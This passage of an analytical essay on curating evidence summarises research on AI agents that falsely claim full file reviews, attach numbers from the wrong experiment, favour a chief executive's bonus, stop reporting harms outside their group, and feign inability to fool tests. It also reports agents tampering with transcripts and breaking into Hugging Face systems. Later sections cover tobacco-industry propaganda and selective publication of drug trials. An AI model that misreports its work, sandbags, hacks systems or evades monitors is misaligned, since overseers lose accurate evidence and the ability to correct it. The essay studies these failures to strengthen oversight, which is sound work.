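| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| All twelve models | 68% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

Grok mostly curated the evidence by not mentioning the gap, while Opus 5 either admitted the gap or made a false claim. As with the sponsored chatbots, a low rate of one fault does not imply a low rate of another.

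The false claims hid defects that the agents had missed. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed even more, 77%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

In a further 1,200 runs with six models, the researchers required or forbade the agents to delegate work to subagents. Delegation led to more complete reviews. But when a review was incomplete, the Claude models' reports were misleading more often with delegation than without it, while the GPT models' reports were misleading nearly every time, with or without it.

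These rates are for demanding tasks. The researchers made the file collections larger and more complicated because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus.

Imitation and trained habit both fit the results better than simple miscounting. An agent that had lost track of a few files should overclaim mostly when it had read nearly everything, but agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Agents may be imitating reviews written by people, which usually imply that the reviewer read the files. Training may also reinforce the habit. Smyth and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that graders who see only a convincing final report may reward the appearance of finished work.

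OpenAI had earlier traced false claims by its o3 model to such grading and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of incomplete runs. The training evidently didn't carry over to these tasks, but this doesn't show what caused the misleading reports.

An experiment could separate the explanations by telling half the agents that the user will compare their report with the log. Strategic agents should make fewer false claims when they expect a check, even if they read no more files. If the false claims come from imitation, they should depend more on the form of the report and be less common when the user asks for a list of files instead of a summary. They should also appear in a model that wasn't trained by reward. Careless agents should sometimes report less work than they did. The benchmark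 couldn't detect that, because it put every run that opened all the files into one category, whatever the report claimed.

### Numbers from the wrong experiment

Agents that write research papers also misreport their work. In the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, nine agents each attempted fifteen open scientific problems, and an AI judge passed only 21 of the 135 papers on research integrity. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, October 2026) examined what had gone wrong.

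The judge rarely found open cheating. It found results written directly into the code in about 1% of checks, but mismatches between the paper and the code in 52%. One paper reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs recorded 320. Another reported ten repetitions, but the agent had run nine.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then traced individual numbers in 18 of the papers. Of 211 numbers that reported a result, 53 lacked support. For 47 of those 53, the value appeared in the agent's files, but for a different experiment, measure or run. After the researchers corrected for how they had sampled the claims, such cases made up 81% of the unsupported numbers. One paper credited its new method with a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline, the simpler method it was supposed to beat. Other papers gave a standard deviation as a mean, or the result of one run as the average of several.

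Finding a reported number in the files is weaker evidence against invention than it seems. When the researchers slightly altered the last digits of reported numbers to make them certainly wrong, 88% of the altered numbers also matched something in the files. A plausible number that an agent made up would therefore usually have matched too. The baseline's score is hard to explain as a coincidence, but one paper's "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 matched only a line recording a program's running time.

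Careless copying would explain many of these errors. Counting how many of them favour the paper's conclusion would test that explanation. Copying the wrong line should weaken the conclusion about as often as it strengthens it, while an agent choosing numbers to impress should mostly make errors that strengthen it.

Carelessness explains less of the agents' behaviour in Owen's InnovationEval, another 2026 study, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise. The agents made many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Their transcripts show that they knew what they were doing. When Owen removed the selection that the task's rules did not allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

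The agents may still have been imitating human researchers, some of whom do the same. A form with a field for the number of runs would help show whether they were. An agent that had only picked up a habit should fill it in correctly, while a strategic one would have a reason to understate the number.

### Whose bonus is at stake

An agent that works for an organisation may adopt the interests of the person it reports to. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, November 2026) tested this in 5,757 trials with eight models from different companies. Each model recommended how much a fictional firm should spend on research or marketing. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million, and cutting the spending would raise that income. The forecast was just above or just below the target.

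Two sentences in the instructions named the person or body the model reported to, and all versions asked for objective advice. So and Imas measured how much more of the budget the models cut when the forecast fell short and the bonus was at risk:

| The model reports to | Extra cut when the bonus is at risk |
|---|---|
| The chief executive | 8.1 percentage points |
| The board | 3.5 points |
| An outside auditor | 4.3 points |

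Some extra caution may be reasonable when a firm is about to miss a target, so the difference between the rows measures loyalty. The chief executive's row exceeds the auditor's by 3.8 points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and exceeds the auditor and board combined by 4.2 points, which is significant.

Two further tests support the result. When the decision was about equipment spending that didn't affect operating income, the models made no extra cut. In the four models tested, the extra cut fell from 12.2 to 4.2 points when the bonus belonged to another executive instead of the model's supervisor.

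Carelessness wouldn't produce a pattern that depends on who gets the bonus. Concealment doesn't fit well either, because the models mentioned the bonus in 41% of the explanations they gave even to the auditor when it was at risk, and some told the chief executive outright that a cut would secure it.

Imitation seems more likely to me than a pursuit of reward, but the paper doesn't settle it.

Business writing is full of managers who cut research to reach a bonus target, and of subordinates who help them. A useful test would be to tell the model that the chief executive has no say in its evaluation or retraining. An agent serving its own reward should then stop pursuing the bonus, while one playing a loyal subordinate should continue.

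Five of the eight models showed the effect clearly and three didn't. Most of the eight were older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026. Telling the models that the bonus was a conflict of interest and that they should disregard it reduced the extra cut from 9.7 points to 1.9. A general request to disclose conflicts had a smaller and less certain effect.

### Agents that share a reward

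The third claim is that the incentive to curate carries over from individuals to organisations. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, November 2026) describes a relevant training run, in which one model was trained to play every role in a small organisation, with a chief executive and up to eight specialists. Every agent received the same reward, which depended on the group's total result.

At ten points in training, the researchers put groups of these agents into three invented situations and ran each one 30 times. In the first, agents could take control from a human committee. In the second, engineers had to decide whether to sign a falsified safety report. In the third, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack. The table shows the share of runs in which the problem was reported to a human authority outside the group. For the second situation, it shows the share of engineers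 who reported it.

| Training step | Taking control | Safety report | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 68% | 77% |
| 170 | 7% or less | 36–38% | 0–3% |
| 190 | 7% or less | 68% | 0% |
| 200 | 7% or less | 53% | 0% |

The agents almost never committed the harmful act itself. None took control or joined the attack, and at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign. They kept refusing, but in two of the three situations they stopped telling anyone outside.

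The agents had noticed the problem. In the cyberattack runs, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluation team 97% to 100% of the time through step 180, falling to 70% by step 200. If their silence was strategic, they should have had something to gain from it, and Zarov and colleagues identify no such gain. They suggest that the habit of reporting may have faded from disuse because training never rewarded reports to outsiders, but their experiments don't isolate the cause.

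They also did not train a single agent on the same tasks with the same computing power for comparison. If such an agent also stopped reporting, the shared reward would not be the cause. Another test would give the agents good news to pass on as well as bad. Disuse should reduce both kinds of report, while curation on the group's behalf should mainly reduce reports of bad news. Until someone runs these tests, the result is a warning about group training and only weak support for the third claim.

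### Why a claim of inability is hard to refute

The reports so far mostly made the agent's work look better than it was, and an overseer with the logs could catch them. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, October 2026) argued that reports that make the work look worse than it was are harder to catch.

Suppose an agent claims it can tell scans of harmless growths from scans of cancers. If a scan of a harmless growth and a scan of a cancer look the same to it, it must give both the same answer, so one answer is wrong. An examiner who knows which is which can therefore refute the claim by testing the agent on both scans.

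Suppose the agent can tell the scans apart but claims that it can't. It can answer as an agent without the ability would, and if its answers match exactly, no behavioural test can distinguish the two. Similarly, a seller who has no proof of quality can't prove that she lacks it.

Mahran's proof assumes that an agent's answer depends only on what it perceives of the question, with no memory of earlier ones. It shows that a matching set of answers exists, but does not show whether a real agent could work them out. Within those limits, passing a test sets a lower bound on an agent's ability, but failing one sets an upper bound only if the agent is cooperating.

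This matters for catastrophic risk because developers may release a powerful system because they believe it can't do some serious harm or wouldn't want to. Their evidence for both comes partly from the system's own answers and reports. If its goals differ from theirs, and the truth would lead them to retrain it or shut it down, it has a reason to curate that evidence, as in the company example. That reason is strongest when overseers most need accurate evidence, and a mistaken release may be impossible to reverse. The experiments above don't establish that current agents curate for this reason, but they do show that overseers can't rely on the reports without checking them.

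Overseers can learn more by using sources the agent doesn't control. Mahran proves that an agent in control of one source, such as its written reasoning, can hide only what all the other sources miss, provided the overseer checks the sources against each other and the agent can't alter the others. Another monitor helps only if it detects a difference that the existing ones miss. This fits the second claim, since an agent can curate more when it controls more of the overseer's evidence.

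Logs are the most obvious such source, and Smyth and colleagues used them to expose false reports. They also describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents, while trying to game a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and experimented with tampering. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of falsified tool records in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. This is stronger evidence of strategic behaviour than any of the experiments provide, because the agents were responding to what they expected the scorer to see.

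## Cigarette makers and the science of smoking

The third claim, that the incentive to curate evidence applies to organisations as well as individuals, needs better evidence than a few runs of AI agents that shared a reward. American cigarette makers provide it because lawsuits forced them to release internal documents, so anyone can compare what their executives told the public with what company scientists had told the executives.

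*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) recounts two pieces of bad news for cigarette makers. In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the world's most widely circulated publication, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". The next year, doctors at Sloan-Kettering in New York reported that mice painted with cigarette tar developed cancer. In December 1953 the heads of the main cigarette companies met with a public relations firm, Hill and Knowlton, to plan a response. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, a 2024 review, the firm's head, John Hill, convinced them that supporting science would be better than shunning it.

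### A pact between rivals

The companies also agreed not to compete on health. No manufacturer would suggest that its cigarettes were less risky than anyone else's, whether because of a filter, a longer butt or better tobacco.

This kept silence from unravelling, because the maker of the least harmful cigarette had promised not to advertise it as such. But each company still had a reason to break the pact, as the industry's leaders knew. Their trade body, the Tobacco Institute, later stressed internally that the industry had to keep "a united front", according to the Department of Justice's brief in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*. If a company followed its own interest, particularly in advertising, "obvious vulnerability would be the result".

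On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. They said they believed their products were not injurious to health, and promised to fund research by scientists "of unimpeachable integrity". They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research, and hired a prominent geneticist to run it. In 1954 the committee sent a pamphlet that stressed favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. For more than forty years the companies maintained that the link between smoking and disease was an open question.

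### What they knew and what they said

The companies had already documented many carcinogens in cigarette smoke when they published the Frank Statement. The federal appeals court's ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009), describes many later contrasts between private knowledge and public statements, including these:

| Subject | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
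| Pregnancy | In about 1969, Philip Morris's head of research informed its president about the risk | In 1971 the president denied on television that there was one |
| Addiction | In 1963 Brown & Williamson's general counsel called nicotine "an addictive drug" | A Tobacco Institute executive compared smokers to chocoholics |
| Low-tar cigarettes | A 1978 British American Tobacco memo noted that smokers who switch take in more smoke to get the same nicotine | The companies promoted these brands as less harmful |
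| Secondhand smoke | Consultants told the industry that a 1981 study linking it to lung cancer was correct | The Tobacco Institute announced that the study contained a statistical error |

Most of the right-hand column describes lying or something close to it, but the companies also curated evidence. Blackstone Today's *DOJ's RICO Win Against Tobacco* (2009) quotes a trial court finding that over about fifty years various companies "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research" and destroyed documents. The court found that they did this to maintain their public positions, protect themselves in lawsuits and avoid regulation.

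Cigarette makers also produced evidence of their own. In a 1981 study, the Japanese researcher Takeshi Hirayama found that heavy smokers' wives had up to twice the usual risk of lung cancer. *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study*, by Hong and Bero, describes how the industry then tried to produce a "credible alternative study". The companies set up a Center for Indoor Air Research in a way meant to "hide" their involvement. Another body, Indoor Air International, presented itself as a learned society, but two tobacco companies paid for it and their law firm ran it.

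The US government sued the cigarette companies in 1999 under a law designed for organised crime. The trial lasted nine months, with nearly 14,000 exhibits. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (Kessler, 2006), the trial judge made more than 4,000 findings of fact and held that the companies had defrauded smokers. She rejected one of the government's allegations, that the companies had deliberately held back less hazardous designs. The appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010. The Department of Justice opposed the companies in court, so its summary of the case deserves some caution, but the companies' lawyer told the appeals court that they were not challenging any finding of fact.

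### How true results can mislead a policymaker

Whether the strategy delayed action against smoking is harder to establish. Many doctors and legislators smoked, and the companies gave money to politicians, so change might have been slow anyway. To isolate the effect of curating evidence, Weatherall and colleagues built a model in which every result that anyone reports is real. It has four parts:

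1. There are two options. A is known to work half the time. B works slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but all anyone knows at first is that its rate is either 55% or 45%. Believing in B corresponds to believing that cigarettes cause cancer.
2. In each round, every scientist who thinks B is probably better tests it a fixed number of times and shares the result with some or all of the others. They update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.
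3. Policymakers do no research. They start out leaning towards A, hear from some of the scientists, and update in the same way.
4. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and passes on to the policymakers only those in which B worked less than half the time.

In many simulations, the scientists become at least 99% sure of B while the policymakers become nearly certain of A. This can be explained by scoring each success of B as +1 and each failure as −1. Because the success rate can only be 55% or 45%, a Bayesian's belief depends only on the starting odds and the total score.

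Suppose 20 scientists each test B ten times per round. An average study scores +1, but by chance 26% of studies have fewer than five successes, and these score about −3 on average. The propagandist has about five of these to pass on each round, with a combined score of about −16. A policymaker who hears from ten scientists directly gets +10 from them and −16 from the propagandist, so she becomes more confident in A even as the evidence for B accumulates. She would have to hear from at least 16 of the 20 scientists to move towards the truth.

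In the simulations too, policymakers are easier to mislead when they hear from fewer scientists, when B is only slightly better than A, and when each study is small. Adding scientists often makes policymakers easier to mislead if they still hear from the same number, because the propagandist can choose from more results that favor A by chance.

Earlier work with similar models found that scientists who share less and take longer to agree are often more likely to reach the truth, because they don't settle on a wrong answer too quickly. But when a propagandist is ahead, the longer debate can leave the public worse informed.

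### Why small studies help the propagandist

In a second version of the model, the propagandist runs his own honest experiments and publishes only those that favour A, as a drug company might do with its trials. If he can afford 1,000 tests of B, an honest report of all of them would score +100 on average. What he can publish against B depends on how he divides them:

| How he divides 1,000 tests | Share of studies that wrongly favour A | Average total score of what he publishes |
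|---|---|---|
| 1,000 studies of one test | 45% | −450 |
| 100 studies of ten | 26% | −79 |
| 10 studies of 100 | 13% | −8 |
| One study of 1,000 | 0.07% | about 0 |

With many small studies, a propagandist can publish only those whose results happen to favor him. A large study mixes favorable and unfavorable results, so he has to publish both or neither. Weatherall and colleagues therefore recommend that funders pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones, or that scientists combine small studies before publishing. But scientists have an incentive to run small studies, because they need to publish often and have little money for each study.

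In this version, more scientists always help the policymakers, because the propagandist can't use their results. Passing on other people's results still often works better for him, since he doesn't have to pay for the research and nobody can dismiss it because of who funded it.

The weakest assumption is that policymakers take every result at face value. Suppose the propagandist sends a policymaker five studies, in which B worked 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3 times out of ten. If she treats them as an ordinary sample, the odds are about 25 to 1 against B. But if she knows that there were 20 studies and that he would have sent every unfavourable one, she can infer that B worked at least half the time in each of the other 15, which makes the odds about 16 to 1 in favour of B.

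Weatherall and colleagues mention such corrections as a possible defence but leave them for later work. Their policymakers may also count the same study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. Removing this double counting weakened the propagandist, although the overall pattern remained. The model shows that curating true results can mislead receivers who don't correct for it, as most newspaper readers in 1954 probably didn't. It can't show how much of the actual delay the industry caused.

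Balanced journalism does less harm in this model than in Shapiro's, where a report of both sides can leave a voter permanently undecided. When a journalist passes on one real result for each side in every round, policymakers still reach the truth because the results that favour B are stronger on average, but they take much longer. Kennedy and Bero, in *Print media coverage of research on passive smoking*, examined 272 newspaper and magazine articles from 1981 to 1994 and found that 62% concluded that the research was controversial.

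### Who wrote the reviews

Most people who want to know what the research says rely on reviews of it. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California published an analysis of 106 reviews on the health effects of passive smoking, which had appeared between 1980 and 1995. The following counts come from the figures in the BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*:

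| Authors | Reviews | Concluded that passive smoking is not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliated with the tobacco industry | 31 | 29 (94%) |
| Not affiliated | 75 | 10 (13%) |
| All | 106 | 39 (37%) |

More than a third of the reviews concluded that there was no harm, so a reader who simply counted them would have thought the question fairly open. Among reviews by unaffiliated authors, the share was about one in eight. But three quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding, so most readers had no easy way to exclude those by affiliated authors.

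The counts don't show that the industry changed anyone's mind. It may have paid authors to reach a conclusion or looked for authors who had already reached it. The effect on the reader is much the same. The second method is safer for an organisation that wants to curate evidence, because the authors believe what they write and have no wrongdoing to admit.

### From individuals to organisations

The simplest reason organisations curate evidence more than individuals do is that they pool the stakes. Suppose doubt about smoking is worth $1,000 a year to each of 50,000 shareholders and employees, and costs $20 million a year to maintain. None of them would pay for it alone, but together they gain $50 million a year, so a manager acting for all of them would pay for it. The cigarette companies also pooled the costs across their industry, paying the Tobacco Institute more than $600 million over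 the roughly four decades it existed.

The penalty falls mostly on the organisation, not on the person who decides. The defendants in the government's case were companies and trade bodies. In 2005 the appeals court ruled that the government could not use this law to make them hand over past profits.

Organisations can also divide the work so that few people need to lie. A lawyer decides which projects to fund, a scientist runs an honest study with industry money, and a press officer quotes the results that reach him. All three may believe what they say, but the public still sees a one-sided selection of results. The cigarette industry had the structure for this, with separate bodies for grants, public relations and legal strategy, and "special projects" that lawyers helped to direct.

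The court record shows, however, that most of the industry's false statements at issue in the case came from chief executives, vice-presidents and heads of research, and Kessler found it "absurd" to think they didn't know the statements were false. William Farone, a scientist who spent eighteen years at Philip Morris, testified that he had never met a scientist there who said that smoking doesn't cause disease.

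The companies might have been harder to convict of fraud if the division of knowledge had been real. They argued on appeal that Kessler had inferred an intention to deceive by combining what different employees knew. The D.C. Circuit also doubted that theory, but it upheld her decision because there was sufficient evidence about what the executives themselves knew. It also accepted that reckless disregard for the truth was enough. Even so, a company has some legal protection if its spokesmen really don't know what its laboratories have found, which gives it a reason to keep them uninformed.

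Funding sincere researchers requires even less dishonesty. The industry's research committee supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. His work was sound and important, and it helped cigarette makers because every other cause of lung cancer made it easier to doubt that smoking was to blame. Weatherall and colleagues use Holman and Bruner's term "industrial selection" for funding scientists whose methods or topics already suit the funder. The money lets these scientists publish more and train more students, which gives the propagandist more favourable results to pass on.

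Companies can use legal privilege to hide how they select evidence. In American law, a party to a lawsuit can usually refuse to hand over confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. A company that runs its research through lawyers can try to claim the same protection for the results. Cigarette makers paid for some research through accounts that their lawyers controlled. In *Seven Days to Go*, Discover quotes Kessler, who wrote that the lawyers "took shelter behind baseless assertions of the attorney client privilege". Even an invalid claim can help a company, since opponents may spend years getting a court to reject it.

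Managers can also soften bad news as they pass it up an organisation. If a scientist puts the chance that a product is dangerous at 50%, and each of four managers lowers the figure by a fifth before passing it on, the chief executive hears about 20%. No single change looks like deception, and each manager avoids an awkward meeting. There is little sign that this kept bad news from the top of Philip Morris, though. In 1977 one of its lawyers warned the president that a jointly sponsored research project had concluded that smoke exposure causes emphysema.

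Softened conclusions are easier to find in published work. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* describes an industry-funded review of cot death whose conclusions about secondhand smoke changed. Defenders of such funding argue that academic authors keep the final say over what they publish, which gives some protection against a funder's edits. Authors may still soften their conclusions because they want to be funded again.

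Methods can spread between organisations when people change jobs. In 1954 the tobacco research committee hired Robert Hockett, who had been the first scientific director of a foundation that the sugar industry set up in 1943 to fund favourable research. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* suggests that he could therefore have taught the tobacco industry what the sugar industry had learned, though his job history can't prove that he did.

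### More people who can leak

Organisations have a disadvantage that a single adviser doesn't have, which is that any member can reveal the secret. If each of N people has a chance p of doing so each year, independently of the others, the secret survives t years with probability

(1 − p)^(N × t)

If 100 people know a secret and each has a 1% chance of revealing it in any given year, the probability that it stays secret for one year is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The probability that it stays secret for forty years is practically zero. Yet the cigarette companies kept much of their internal knowledge from the public for about that long, and many more than 100 people must have known some of it.

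One explanation is that 1% is too high. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated the rate from three secrets that insiders eventually exposed: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance of internet users, the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis, and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. The estimates run from about 0.0004% to 0.0245% per person per year. Even the highest of them changes the result completely:

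| People who know | Yearly chance that each leaks | Survives 1 year | Survives 10 years | Survives 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0% |
| 10 | 1% | 90% | 37% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.0245% | 98% | 78% | 38% |

These estimates are deliberately low. Grimes wanted to show that huge hoaxes, such as a faked moon landing, would fail even if the conspirators were very good at keeping secrets. For the surveillance programme, he therefore counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff, although far fewer probably knew about it. If only 300 did, the rate would be about a hundred times higher, at 0.04%, still far below 1%. But the estimates are also biased upward, because the sample can't include secrets that nobody has exposed.

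Grimes's formula differs slightly from the one above. It uses the probability of at least one leak in a year in place of the average number of leaks, which gives the 100 people a 53% chance of keeping the secret for the year instead of 37%. This hardly affects the estimates, but under his formula a secret has at least a 37% chance of lasting a year, however many people know it.

The more important assumptions are that people leak independently and that one leak is enough. Colleagues share an employer, loyalties and a fear of the same consequences, so if one stays silent, the others probably will too. A warning may also be ignored. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI's forensic problems in 1998, had written hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, which they ignored. In the Tuskegee case, people raised ethical questions in the mid-1960s, but the secrecy lasted until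 Peter Buxtun's disclosures ended it in 1972.

An organisation can reduce the damage from a leak as well as its likelihood. An employee who knows only one part of the work can reveal only that part, and he may have no proof if the company has destroyed the documents or moved them to its lawyers. Public doubt also limits the damage. A former employee who said in 1970 that cigarettes cause cancer would have been repeating what the Surgeon General had said in 1964, which the companies were already disputing.

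The propagandist in the model has even less to fear, because he has no scientific secrets for an insider to reveal. Every study he passes on is real, and most are already public. An insider could disclose that he was selecting the studies, but a receiver would still have to find the others to learn what they showed.

Much of the evidence came out because courts and settlements forced the companies to release it. Researchers published the first studies of the industry's internal documents in 1995, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*. Liggett, a smaller company that mostly sold discount cigarettes, broke with its rivals. It admitted that smoking is addictive and causes cancer, and helped the government and the states in their cases against the other companies. Kessler found that Liggett had withdrawn from the conspiracy, and she imposed no order on it.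 She ordered most of the others to publish corrective statements and, according to Tobacco Control Laws' summary of *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al*, to keep their litigation documents open to the public for another 15 years.

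## Antidepressant trials and compulsory registration

Cigarette makers' internal files became public only after decades of lawsuits. For prescription drugs, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has an independent record from the start, because companies must show it their trials before selling a drug in the United States. Anyone who compares that record with the medical journals can find the trials that doctors would not have seen there.

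Before a trial, the company sends the FDA a protocol that sets out how it will collect and analyse the data. When it applies for approval, it has to report the results using those methods and submit the raw data, which FDA statisticians analyse themselves. The company can't leave out a trial with bad results, because the agency already knows about it. Doctors relied on journals, and no law required a company to publish there. They therefore couldn't tell how many trials had been run, like the buyers who don't know how many reviews a seller started with.

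### From 51% positive to 94%

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared FDA records with published papers for 12 antidepressants that the agency approved between 1987 and 2004. The manufacturers had registered 74 placebo-controlled trials with the FDA, involving 12,564 patients. The researchers searched for a paper on each trial and wrote to the manufacturer when they couldn't find one.

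The FDA judged each trial by its primary outcome, the main measure named in the protocol. It called some trials questionable, including those that missed the primary outcome but found benefits on several other outcomes.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with that judgement | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
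| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The share of positive trials rises in two steps:

1. In the FDA's record, 38 of 74 trials are positive, or 51%.
2. Leaving out the 23 unpublished trials, only one of them positive, gives 37 of 51, or 73%.
3. Counting the 11 recast trials as positive gives 48 of 51, or 94%.

Omission and recasting each added about 21 percentage points. Nine of the 11 recast papers left out the planned primary outcome, and the other two gave more prominence to a better result. Of the 48 positive papers, 23% described trials that the FDA had not judged positive.

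Turner and colleagues also measured the drugs' effect size, which is the difference between the average results on the drug and on placebo, divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32% higher. In the FDA's data, the published trials averaged 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.15. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore accounts for about 0.06 of the 0.10 difference, and the way papers reported the published trials accounts for about 0.04.

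The inflation ranged from 11% to 69% between drugs, enough to change their order. Escitalopram had a slightly larger effect size than nefazodone in the FDA's data (0.31 against 0.26) but a smaller one in the journals (0.36 against 0.44).

All 12 drugs still beat placebo when the researchers pooled all the trials, so the journals exaggerated a real benefit. The exaggeration matters to a doctor weighing that benefit against side effects. The count of unpublished trials may be slightly too high, because the researchers ignored articles that covered several trials.

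### What each part of the disclosure rule blocks

The public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but companies were slow to use it. In 2004 the ICMJE, a committee of medical journal editors, announced that its 11 member journals would consider a trial only if its investigators had registered it by the time the first patient enrolled. In 2005 registrations rose by 73% over five months. In 2007 Congress made registration compulsory for many trials and required their sponsors to post results within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome. The full rules did not take effect until 2017. Violations can bring fines of more than $10,000 a day.

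| Part of the rule | What it blocks |
|---|---|
| Registration at the start | Hiding the fact that a trial took place |
| A named primary outcome | Presenting whichever outcome worked as the main one |
| A deadline for results | Withholding the results of a trial that people know about |

Registration alone helps, because a doctor who knows that a trial has finished but sees no published results can count that against the drug. The deadline for reporting results is meant to save her from having to guess what they were.

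Naming the outcome in advance matters because a trial usually measures many things. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better than placebo on any one measure. With ten independent measures, the chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%, and with twenty it is 40%. Real measures overlap, so the true figures are lower, but a company that can choose the outcome after seeing the results still has a much better chance of having a favorable one to advertise.

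The commitment has to come before anyone sees the results. According to ClinicalTrials.gov's *Frequently Asked Questions*, US law generally allows registration up to 21 days after the first participant enrols, while the journals require it before enrolment begins. Researchers can rarely tell within those 21 days how a depression trial will turn out.

### Antidepressants after 2008

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four drugs approved from 2008 to 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the drugs' 30 trials positive, and all 15 appeared in journals as positive. Of the other 15, seven appeared with their unfavorable results reported as such, and six never appeared.

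The last two trials appeared only in a joint paper, which pooled their data and changed the method of handling patients who dropped out. The combined result was significant with that method. The trials' separate, non-significant results appeared on the fifth page of the results section.

Doctors therefore saw a more accurate record than before. Journals openly reported 47% of the non-positive trials, up from 11% for the older drugs by a slightly revised count. If the joint paper counts as two positive trials, 17 of the 24 published trials (71%) appeared positive, compared with 50% in the FDA's record. The effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data. This gap was half the earlier one, and it disappeared when the researchers included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

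The improvement was uneven. For the two drugs approved in 2013, the journal articles matched the FDA's findings on every trial. For vilazodone, approved in 2011, doctors could read about both positive trials and none of the five negative ones.

Registration fits this pattern well. The follow-up lists a registry number for 22 of the 30 trials, and all 22 were published in journals. The six unpublished trials are all among the eight with no number. Registration may not have caused publication, though, because journals required it of companies that planned to publish. It also didn't prevent recasting, since both trials in the joint paper had registry numbers. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part in the improvement, but accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have achieved much of it without them.

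### Heart trials before and after 2000

The best-known evidence on naming outcomes in advance comes from large heart trials funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) collected 55 trials of drugs and dietary supplements. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

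Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the main outcome. If their investigators had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of the later trials might have reported a success, not far below the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations:

- *Tougher comparisons.* A new drug has more trouble beating an effective treatment than a placebo, but 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo.
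- *Less industry influence.* Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, and their influence should favour positive results anyway.
- *Fewer good drugs to test.* Nearly all the trials tested treatments that had already shown promise in earlier studies.
- *Better ordinary care.* As standard treatment improves, a new drug has less room to add anything. Kaplan and Irvin accept that this could explain some of the drop.
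- *Closer supervision.* The institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

A change in what the trials measured doesn't seem to explain the drop either. The earlier trials relied more on outcomes such as blood pressure or artery width, which are easier to change than death rates. But even among trials whose main outcome was death or illness, the share with a benefit fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21, by a rough count from the published list.

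The dates are a problem for the simplest version of the registration explanation. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before the registry opened in 2000, so their investigators must have registered them partway through. Registering could still have committed them to an outcome if they hadn't yet seen the results. Kaplan and Irvin make no causal claim, and the evidence doesn't support a strong one, because it comes from only 55 trials with one funder and much else changed around 2000.

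### A deadline with few consequences

*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers all 4,209 trials that the registry showed were due to report under the 2017 rules by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of them and on time or late for 64%. The on-time share had stopped improving in mid-2018. Some of the missing results may have appeared in journals, which the study didn't cover.

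An earlier study, Anderson and colleagues' *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (2015), found that 13% of trials reported results within a year and 38% reported them at any time. It included some trials that the law didn't cover, so the improvement since then may be smaller than it looks.

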